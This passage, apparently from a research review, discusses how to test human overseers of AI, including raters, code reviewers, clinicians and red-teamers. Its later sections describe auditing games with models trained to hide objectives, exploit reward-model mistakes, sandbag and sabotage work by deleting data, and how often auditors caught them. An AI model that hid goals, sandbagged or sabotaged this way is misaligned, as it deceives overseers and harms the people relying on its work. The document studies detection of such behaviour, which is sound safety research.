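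Raters seem to call many flawed examples flawless. OpenAI ran a version of CriticGPT on training examples that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem and a person rechecked the example, that person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second rater checked flawless-rated examples without a critic, the rating fell substantially in only 6% of cases. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only examples the critic had picked out, and a confident criticism may have talked some people into a lower rating. But a developer who used "flawless" ratings as an answer key would certainly mark some good reviewers wrong for reporting real flaws.

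Practising on inserted errors can also narrow what a reviewer looks for. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, and one version learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. People who prepared for a test of inserted bugs might do the same. Similarly, Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting bad code from a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but not much better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on approval.

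A clear advantage of inserted bugs is that markers can agree about them. OpenAI's contractors agreed much more often on whether a review mentioned a specific known bug than on whether it was comprehensive. But contractors gave their own descriptions of bugs higher marks than independent markers did, so the person who inserts an error should not mark the answers. Every program in OpenAI's two comparisons had a known bug, so the results do not show how often a reviewer would reject good code.

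### Testing the rater together with the assistant

Raters who use an AI assistant should be tested with the assistant switched on, and cases where it is wrong should be scored separately. Google DeepMind did this for fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge sentences from a chatbot's answers, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

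Unaided raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. When raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the first group but did significantly worse than unaided raters on the second, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When they saw only search results and quotations, they were right on 79.3% of the first group and 64.0% of the second. The 64.0% was not significantly different from the unaided figure, so this help did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong.

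An average score can hide this difference. If raters who saw the full output were no more accurate overall than unaided raters, they must have been right only about 40% of the time when the AI was wrong. Suppose a tester used everyday sentences on which the AI was right 95% of the time, and raters were as accurate as before both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Those with the full output would score 84% and the unaided ones 71%, so the tester would certify the people who were worst at catching the AI's mistakes. The tester therefore has to add cases on which the AI is wrong, as mammogram testers add cases with cancer.

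*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a newer model and a wider range of questions. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw the two answers it considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The participants were members of the public rather than specialists. The comparison used only 122 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

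Reliance on the assistant is not always so harmful. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant fails to respond. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and accepting its advice did more good than harm. The researchers counted an error as over-reliance only if people with the AI followed its wrong advice and people without it got the same item right. This rule would also suit a certification test because it separates errors the assistant caused from errors people would have made anyway.

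The tester should also include errors that the assistant does not mention. A reviewer who only edits the assistant's list could catch wrong entries in it but miss every error it leaves out.

### When a score goes out of date

Practice can make an old score misleading, as can a new model, a different time limit or a new tool. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters for a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped, and the version with the AI's full output and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate. The researchers attribute the change to practice, although some weaker raters may also have left the pool. Either way, a rule that raters should always use a particular assistant would have started to reduce accuracy even though the assistant had not changed.

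Retesting everyone after every change would be expensive. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 52%, as happened on programming. If one rater judges 25 wrong outputs from each model, the difference between her two scores has a standard error of about 13.5 percentage points, so an 18-point fall could easily be due to chance. With 100 wrong outputs from each model, the standard error is just under 7 points. But if ten raters each judge 25 wrong outputs from each model, the standard error of their average change is only about 4 points, ignoring differences between raters.

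A developer could therefore try out each new model on a small group of raters and retest everyone only if the group does worse. Each rater would then need an individual test, because some raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues did not get worse. The outputs used in these tests have to come from the new model, because a test made from the old model's mistakes would not cover the new kinds of error that training had introduced.

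### Answer keys for work beyond the rater's skill

Answer keys become harder to make as models do work that the tester can't judge either. Inserted errors are the simplest solution. The tester starts with an output known to be sound and adds a mistake, which takes much less skill than finding one. But somebody still has to establish that the original was sound, and the test doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thinks to insert.

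Another solution is to use stronger experts. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in a "sandwiching" experiment, the model is more capable than the people overseeing it but less capable than the experts who write the answer key. The experts take no part until marking begins. Some of the questions that Xu and colleagues used fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a majority vote of ordinary people matched the specialists' answer key 44.3% of the time, and the AI matched it 68.2% of the time.

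*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reported the first experiment of this kind. People answered difficult questions under a time limit with help from an unreliable chatbot. The instructions warned that the chatbot tended to stick to its mistakes, and advised people to restart it several times and check that its quotations were real. According to McAleese and colleagues, the people and the chatbot together did better than either alone.

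In sandwiching, the stronger judges can have more time instead of more expertise. The people who wrote the answer key for the reading task had as long as they liked, while the raters had three minutes. Either way, sandwiching tests whether weaker judges can reach the same verdict as stronger ones. It can't show how they would do on outputs that no available expert can judge, or reveal errors that experts and raters both miss. It also suits questions of fact better than questions of value.

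Testers can sometimes check a rater's judgment against later outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true or approved code crashed in use. These outcomes can expose errors that no expert noticed, as in the Dutch screening trial. But that trial took seven years, and a developer may replace an AI model within months. Many errors also never come to light, especially if nobody acts on the output. And a bad outcome doesn't always mean that the rater made a mistake, because the evidence available at the time may have supported the output.

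In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a computer can provide the answer key. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A tester could give raters ordinary written versions of proofs, some of them faulty, and use the formal versions to mark their verdicts. The rater's skill would still matter, because the computer does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. Most of what raters judge, such as medical advice or a summary of a contract, can't be put in this form. Software tests are easier to write but much weaker, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

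### Changing one fact

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes how to make an answer key for scientific work. An instructor starts with a report whose results have been worked out independently, then makes a copy with one fact changed. In the paper's example, a student synthesizes adipic acid from cyclohexene. The 2.23 grams of cyclohexene could produce at most 3.97 grams of adipic acid, so the 2.20 grams the student obtained is a yield of 55.5%. Changing the 2.20 to 4.80 raises the yield to 121%, which is impossible for a pure product. Even a marker who could not have judged the chemistry can check this arithmetic.

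So far the protocol has been used to test a chatbot rather than people. Lavinda asked ChatGPT to evaluate the sound report and five altered ones, each in a new conversation. It found three of the five alterations immediately and the other two after a message saying that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. When given the same message about the sound report, it raised some speculative doubts but kept to the correct yield. Without the sound report, a tester would have seen that the hint helped ChatGPT find alterations, but not that it also caused unnecessary suspicion.

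One of the altered reports gave the volume of cyclohexene as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT at first accepted this volume and calculated a yield of 51.2%. After the hint, it identified the unit error but still gave the yield as 51.2%, when the corrected figure was 55.5%. A test for raters should give separate marks for noticing an error and for correcting it, if the job involves both.

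A tester using this method with people would have to keep each rater from seeing both versions of a report, since comparing them would reveal which one was altered. With 40 pairs, one rater could judge 20 sound reports and 20 altered ones, each from a different pair, and another rater could judge the other version from each pair. The tester could then measure both a hit rate and a false alarm rate on closely matched reports.

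The evidence for the protocol is still limited to six conversations, which Lavinda scored alone while knowing which reports had been altered. Some of the alterations also changed more than one detail. The method doesn't test whether raters can resist a report that argues consistently for a wrong answer. In an altered report, everything except the changed fact still supports the right answer, whereas the model that Wen and colleagues trained on approval produced whole arguments for the wrong one. Testers could make the task more realistic by having an AI model rewrite the rest of the report to agree with the false fact.

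## Developers and physicians checking a fallible AI

Raters only have to judge an output, but operational overseers also have to act when it is wrong, for example by correcting the code or rejecting the diagnosis. Researchers have tested this with programmers supervising a coding agent and with clinicians using diagnostic AI. In each case the AI was sometimes wrong, and many people accepted its errors.

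### Silent defects from a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python functions. Most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each task came with a list of requirements and automatic checks, and participants could submit code only after it passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, so code that passed could still be wrong.

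The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In a third of the tasks, its first version was correct. In another third, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained why. In the rest, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a requirement. For example, in a task to total a member's charges, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

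Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had done, and then did three more. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most programmers do at work. Because of the prevalence effect, the share of defects resolved in ordinary work could be even lower.

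Few participants skipped checking altogether. The researchers traced how far they got with each silent defect:

| Step | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it | 9 | 17 |

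(Participants resolved one more defect in each round by a different route.)

In both rounds, more participants failed at choosing a relevant check than at any other step. Many reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In the first round, four participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

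An employer can use an assessment that records these steps to see what training someone needs. A person who runs irrelevant tests needs practice in using the requirements to work out what could go wrong. A person who overlooks a wrong total might do better by writing down the expected answer before running the code. An employer who only counted how many tests each person ran would miss both problems.

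### Confidence and other signs of good checking

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 (79%) of the 43 solutions that still had a silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. If a company ordered a second review only when the first reviewer's confidence was 3 or lower, the second reviewer would see 9 of those 43 faulty solutions.

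Experience with AI agents did not predict success either, so an employer can't assume that people who often delegate work to agents are good at checking it. Self-reported programming skill was a better predictor. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent defects each, so the 17% and 57% represent about 2 of 12 defects and 8 of 14.

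People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on the ones they got wrong. Some of that difference must come from the time it takes to fix a defect. In successful attempts, participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones), when they were probably reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict success. A company that monitored its reviewers' keystrokes might penalise those doing the most useful work.

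Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one of their two silent defects and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. A company could ask reviewers to say when they were less thorough than usual, and recheck that work first. It couldn't use the ratings to compare two reviewers, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others.

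### Two defects are too few to certify anyone

Of the 35 people with results for both silent defects, 6 resolved both, 13 resolved neither and 16 resolved one. If each person had had a 28% chance of success in the first round and a 51% chance in the second, about 5 would be expected to resolve both, 12 neither and 18 one. The results are close to what luck alone would produce, even though the participants' skills surely differed.

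The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, a difference that the researchers' pilot had not revealed. Random assignment accounted for this when the researchers compared groups, but in a licensing test it would be unfair to a candidate who got the hardest task.

A test with 30 silent defects of known difficulty would measure a person's hit rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Tasks in the study took just under 8 minutes on average, so 30 of them would take about four hours. Adding tasks where the AI's output is correct, to measure false alarms, would make the test longer.

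### A diagnostic AI that gradually fails

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system was breaking down. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's advice. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

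With the AI's advice, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first stage and 58% in the last. From the second stage onwards, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working unaided. Half the participants classified each recording once before seeing the AI's advice, which provided the measure of unaided accuracy. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so harder recordings or tiredness can't explain the decline.

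In the last stage, participants had only two possible answers and the AI always recommended the wrong one. An accuracy of 58% therefore means they followed wrong advice 42% of the time. As another warning sign, the researchers had paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

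The early part of the decline would have been hard to see. A physician who is right 80% of the time unaided, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would agree with the AI on about 7.4 of the first ten recordings, 5.6 of the next ten, 5 of the third ten and 2 of the last ten. Nobody could be sure of a change from 7.4 to 5.6 after so few cases, but eight disagreements out of ten should be obvious. Participants' trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, but their confidence in their own answers fell about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

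A hospital could easily have seen the first drop in agreement by pooling the 480 classifications from each stage. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers use monitoring software to detect such drops. This seems a better safeguard than certifying individuals to notice slow changes, and certifiers could then focus the individual test on single wrong outputs.

They also propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first stage, because the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time. In the other three stages, participants met the first standard but failed the second. Certifiers would have to state which standard they used. The first matters more to a hospital deciding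 whether to add a physician to an automatic system, and the second matters more to one deciding whether to give its physicians an AI assistant.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which means arranging a task so that people have to think it through. It did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. In the last stage, people who judged first were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw it from the start.

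That gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 7 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. But the same figures make a large benefit in that stage unlikely. People in this group had often reached the right answer on their own, and some gave it up when the AI disagreed.

Judging first helps a tester even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because each pair of answers shows whether the AI corrected the person, misled her or made no difference.

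### How to measure automation bias

Measuring automation bias, like studying default judgments, requires knowing what people would have decided without the AI. Comparing those decisions with the ones people make using the AI can also show whether a model's accuracy carries over to the clinician who uses it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the assumption that it does as seldom examined.

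In a trial with knee scans, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 MRI scans, once with an AI system and once without it, two weeks apart. Some started with the AI and others without. Surgery had established the correct diagnosis for some patients, and three senior specialists decided the rest. The trial produced 8,000 pairs of diagnoses, which divide up as follows:

| Clinician's two diagnoses | AI was right | AI was wrong |
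|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Right alone, wrong with the AI | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong alone, right with the AI | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Wrong both times | 0.3% | 1.3% |

In 1.7% of cases (132), a clinician was right alone but wrong after wrong advice from the AI, which the researchers counted as automation bias. These cases made up 46% of all the errors clinicians made with the AI, and 24% of the cases in which the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone (1.7 out of 7.0). The 24% figure is the most useful for certification because it depends least on how often the AI is wrong.

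Overall, the AI raised clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but on the scans it got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 77% to 67%.

Some of the apparent bias may be inconsistency between clinicians' first and second readings. In 0.8% of cases, clinicians changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one even though the AI's advice was wrong, so people evidently change their minds between readings for other reasons. A group that read the scans twice without the AI would have shown how often this happens. When people judge first and see the advice a moment later, they have less time to change their minds for other reasons, but they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given, which would also distort the measurement.

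Measuring one person's bias also takes many cases. The AI was wrong on about 18 of the 200 scans, and the average clinician got about 14 of those right without the AI. For someone misled 24% of the time, 14 cases give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A tester could include more scans that the AI gets wrong, as the heart-sound trial did with its recordings, but candidates might then be more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work.

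On average, the AI misled each sports medicine expert 1.6 times and corrected them 4 times. It misled each clinician from outside the specialty 4.5 times but corrected them 36 times, so the experts were misled more often per correction. A test that failed people simply for being misled would therefore exclude many of those the AI helped most, which would make sense only if better-qualified people were available to do the work.

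The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and none thought the AI had misled them. In training, all the participants had seen examples of the AI's mistakes and learned not to rely on it when it reported low confidence, but they still followed some of its low-confidence errors. The researchers estimated that hiding the AI's advice on the 16 riskiest scans would have prevented 42% of the cases in which it misled participants, but also 3% of those in which it corrected them. They used the same readings to identify those scans and to estimate the benefit, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. Even so, changing what the AI displays may prevent some errors with less effort than training or testing its users.

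### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* measured experts' doubts separately from their decisions by asking how much they agreed with each of the AI's scores. Their answers distinguished planted errors from correct scores fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77. The experts caught 55% of the planted scores four points away from the AI's original score, but only 29% of those two points away.

The experts rarely revised their initial scores after seeing the AI's, even when shown a planted error. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they failed to act, because an expert who thinks the AI's score is wrong has good reason to keep her own. Of the roughly 66 scores that experts changed after seeing a planted error, only about 11 moved towards the error and away from the right answer. The experts also couldn't overrule the AI's score, as an overseer would need to do. The physicians who gave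 up correct diagnoses are a better example of people failing to act on their own judgment.

In the coding study, 30 of the participants who followed the steps in the table recognised the defect, and 26 of those 30 resolved it. Telling the other four to be more vigilant wouldn't have helped, because they needed better programming skills or more persistence. A certification test should mark detection and correction separately, and also record what the candidate decided to do.

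All these experiments made it easy to disagree with the AI. In a hospital, a junior doctor who overrules the system may have to defend the decision to a senior colleague and keep a patient waiting. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue, in a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, that a clinician's judgment protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge it and has a practical way to intervene. A test can measure knowledge, but the employer decides how much time and authority people have. With a six-minute limit per task, many of the people who resolved silent defects in the coding study would have run out of time.

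Testers could make the decision to override the AI more realistic by requiring candidates to justify it in writing, or by having someone play a manager who asks why the work is late. Candidates who notice an error but let it through under that pressure would need different help from those who never noticed it.

### Practice, feedback and suspicion

Participants in the coding study were nearly twice as successful in the second round, after seeing their first results. They checked more relevant things and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement probably came from learning. The feedback also showed them that code that looked sound could be faulty, and one participant said it had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

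A certification test would have the same problem, since anyone who had taken it, or talked to someone who had, would expect traps. Giving all candidates a practice round with feedback would be fairer, but the test would then measure how well they work when forewarned. The first-round result of 28% is probably closer to how these people would do in ordinary work, and the second-round result of 51% to what they can do when they suspect a trap. An employer needs to know both, and could measure the first by planting defects in everyday work without notice.

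Suspicion may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, and success was about the same before any visible failure (39%) as after one (40%), so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly treat the result as suggestive. It is still a good reason to vary the order of items in a test, so that an obvious failure doesn't alert some candidates just before a difficult defect.

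Practice can also make an AI assistant look more useful than it is. In *EduPanel*, experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores and comments. But they were rating the same videos for the second time, and no comparison group rated them twice without the AI.

### What developers check at work

A coding agent can do damage that never appears in its code. For example, it may ask for permission to run a command that deletes data or to read a file that contains passwords. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely.

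Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, which suggests that training that only warns people about the risks may not help much. The survey can't show why. Perhaps the heaviest users of agents both hear about more incidents and get tired of approving requests. The researchers also had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", and the remaining answers were self-reported.

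Approving actions without reading them isn't always careless. Wu and colleagues cite records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have stopped examining every step and started watching for signs of trouble. That works if they can foresee the damage and undo it, but not if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or reverse.

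A certificate in code review therefore shouldn't count as evidence that someone can approve an agent's actions. A separate test could present a series of permission requests, nearly all harmless, and record whether the candidate stops the few that are dangerous. The series would have to be long enough to bore candidates, since the test is partly meant to measure how well they catch dangerous requests when bored.

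Interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) suggest why review itself is difficult. The 17 developers interviewed were mostly very experienced, and 12 came from the large technology company where the researchers worked. They had a great deal of code to review, and found it harder to understand because they had not written it. When they asked an agent to fix one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Some coped by treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, an approach that would have missed every silent defect in the experiment.

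How carefully developers checked the code also depended on the project. One developer read every line for serious systems, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Both choices may be sensible, but an employer can't predict from a test score which one a developer will make on a given day. The interviews date from the summer of 2025, and agents have since become more capable, so developers probably have even more unfamiliar code to review.

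Workload widens the gap between test and job. Most of the developers in the survey said agents had lightened their work, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. A realistic test would give candidates something else to do at the same time, or take place at the end of a working day.

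### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing the work, and an AI system takes that practice away. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983, when industrial automation was turning operators into supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and reserve work for them that maintains their skills. Their position paper does not test whether these measures work.

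The experimental evidence is strongest for people who are still learning. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it. Those who delegated all the coding declined the most. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), which attributes the finding to Anthropic, people who used the AI to ask about concepts scored above 65%. How people use AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it, although keen learners are probably also more likely to ask such questions.

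This study measured how much people learned, so it provides little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have. The result is still worrying for a company that needs reviewers, because a junior developer who delegates everything may never become able to check an agent's work. Anthropic, which as an AI company has no commercial reason to exaggerate that risk, has warned that gains in productivity may come "at the cost of skills necessary to validate AI-written code" (quoted in *Vibe Coding*, 2026).

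Fewer young people may be getting the chance to learn. *Vibe Coding* cites American payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. The review blames AI for breaking the path from junior to senior developer, and *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) raises the same concern. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Whatever the cause, companies that hire fewer juniors now will later have fewer experienced people to certify.

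Employers can't rely on overseers to report a decline in their own skills. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person felt that their own coding skills were "getting rusty", but *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a 2024 finding that people may not notice the loss. Employers should therefore retest overseers both with and without the AI. If someone's results hold up with the AI but get worse without it, that person has become more dependent on it and may be less able to catch its mistakes.

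If physicians recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's advice, an employer could track their unaided skill during ordinary work. Suppose a physician reads 50 cases a day, and the software hides the AI's advice on a random 5% of them until she has recorded her diagnosis. In 200 working days she would make about 500 unaided diagnoses, which the hospital could compare with later test results. If she was right about 80% of the time, the difference in her accuracy between one half-year and the next would have a standard error of less than 4 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points would stand out. The extra step would take time, but Schlicker and colleagues think making independent judgments may also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

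## Testing red-teamers with models that contain planted flaws

Raters and overseers judge the outputs they are given, but a red-teamer has to find the bad ones first. A chatbot will answer any question in any wording, and it may misbehave only in long conversations or only with one kind of user. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares AI red-teaming with older kinds of security testing, notes that testers often don't know how to find failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations. Since nobody has a full list of a model's flaws, we can't tell what share of them a red-teamer found.

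Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. Someone who holds 500 typical conversations with it has a 39% chance of seeing this at least once, and would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance. A skilled red-teamer might guess where to look and find the problem in an hour. An employer can't interpret a report of no failures without knowing how good the search was.

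Counting failures doesn't measure skill either, because a tester who finds 50 in a bad model may be less skilled than one who finds two in a good model. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Anthropic has described red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests.

To score a red-teamer, an examiner needs a model with a known flaw, which is usually trained into it. Researchers call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In an auditing game, one group trains the model and another tries to find the flaw. The method is similar to testing code reviewers with inserted bugs, but the flaw is a tendency that may show in many outputs or almost none.

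### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

Anthropic described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to exploit mistakes in reward models, which predict raters' choices, and to hide this. The model learned about these mistakes mostly from invented documents, which stated, for example, that reward models favour answers that end by recommending a film.

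In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a public copy using the same documents, which describe 52 supposed mistakes. Like the original researchers, they left some of these mistakes out of the later training. The copy exploited those as well, so it had apparently learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. To win the game, a team had to uncover that aim, and noticing only a symptom such as the film recommendations was not enough.

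Three of the four human teams succeeded. That is encouraging, given that the model was trained to keep its aim secret, but with only four teams, the long-run success rate of similar teams could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the game tested their skill on only one case. It included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often the teams would have wrongly accused one.

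The game is also hard to repeat. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't play again once they know the answer, that auditors differ in skill, and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. A certifying body would need a steady supply of new flawed models, much as the Pap smear programmes needed slides.

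### A game with harmless models

The UK AI Security Institute added harmless models to its own auditing game. Three or four people prepared five models for a testing team of similar size (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two were sandbagging, or doing worse on tests than they could. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as switching languages.

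The testers could compare the models with a weaker one that they knew to be harmless. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, question the models and examine their internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models to see whether their scores improved. The testers then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to give at least 90% for both sandbagging models and no more than 50% for the harmless ones. A referee also had to rate their evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

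| Model | Truth | Testers' estimate, first phase | Testers' estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, was "the only model that should be deployed". They had caught the other sandbagging model but wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. If the game had included only the sandbagging models, the team would have looked half successful because there would have been no harmless models to flag.

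In the second phase, the testers gave both Maple and Oak an estimate of 49%. This counted as correct for Maple and wrong for Oak, although the testers were in effect undecided about both. The AUC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the estimates. It rose from 0.33 in the first phase to 0.58 in the second, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

These results can't show how the team compares with any other. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the first phase doesn't show that the team did worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (not counting five used in a trial game) and one team are too few to estimate detection rates. The testers also ran out of time before retraining Yew at all, or Oak on the task where it was sandbagging. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have corrected both mistakes, so the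 score partly reflects how the testers spent their time.

More models would make the test more reliable, but the team spent 48 person-hours per model over the two phases. At that rate, a test with 20 flawed and 20 harmless models would take 1,920 person-hours, about a year's work for one person.

### Five out of five in two hours

An Anthropic researcher did much better on a test that was probably much easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An AI auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, one of the study's authors, then had two hours to review the agent's reports, a job he also does in the company's real audits. He identified all five models correctly. The chance of doing so by tossing a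 coin for each model is 3%.

The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and some of them stated their intentions outright. The harmless models made the task harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. But the difference from the British result is probably due more to concealment than to the red-teamers' skill. A certificate that gave the number of flawed models a red-teamer caught would mean very little unless it also measured how well the flaws were hidden.

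### The person, the team or the tools

Bowman and the agent reached the five correct answers together. Reading all 2,100 conversations would have left Bowman about three and a half seconds for each, so he needed the agent to pick out the suspicious ones. But the agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the relevant conversations for the other two, but this was not apparent from the summary, and Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

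The clearest evidence about tools comes from tests in which an AI model took the red-teamer's place. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model to show each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, made 16 attempts at each of the 56 versions with every set of tools. Using ordinary conversation alone, it identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%, and the worst lowered it to 22.3%. Because the investigator was the same throughout, differences in skill can't explain the gap.

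Tools also affected which flaws the investigator found. With only ordinary conversation, it detected a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, and a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong in 17. When it also had summaries from another AI auditor, the figures were 37 and 41. It relied too much on the summaries and explored less for itself. It never used one particular tool in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. A person taking a red-team test with unfamiliar software might do the same, so candidates should have time to practise with the tools beforehand.

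The scoring in *AuditBench* would be too generous for a certificate. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one was right. Developers would soon ignore a red-teamer who reported nine imaginary problems for every real one. An examiner could subtract marks for wrong guesses or, as in the British game, include harmless models.

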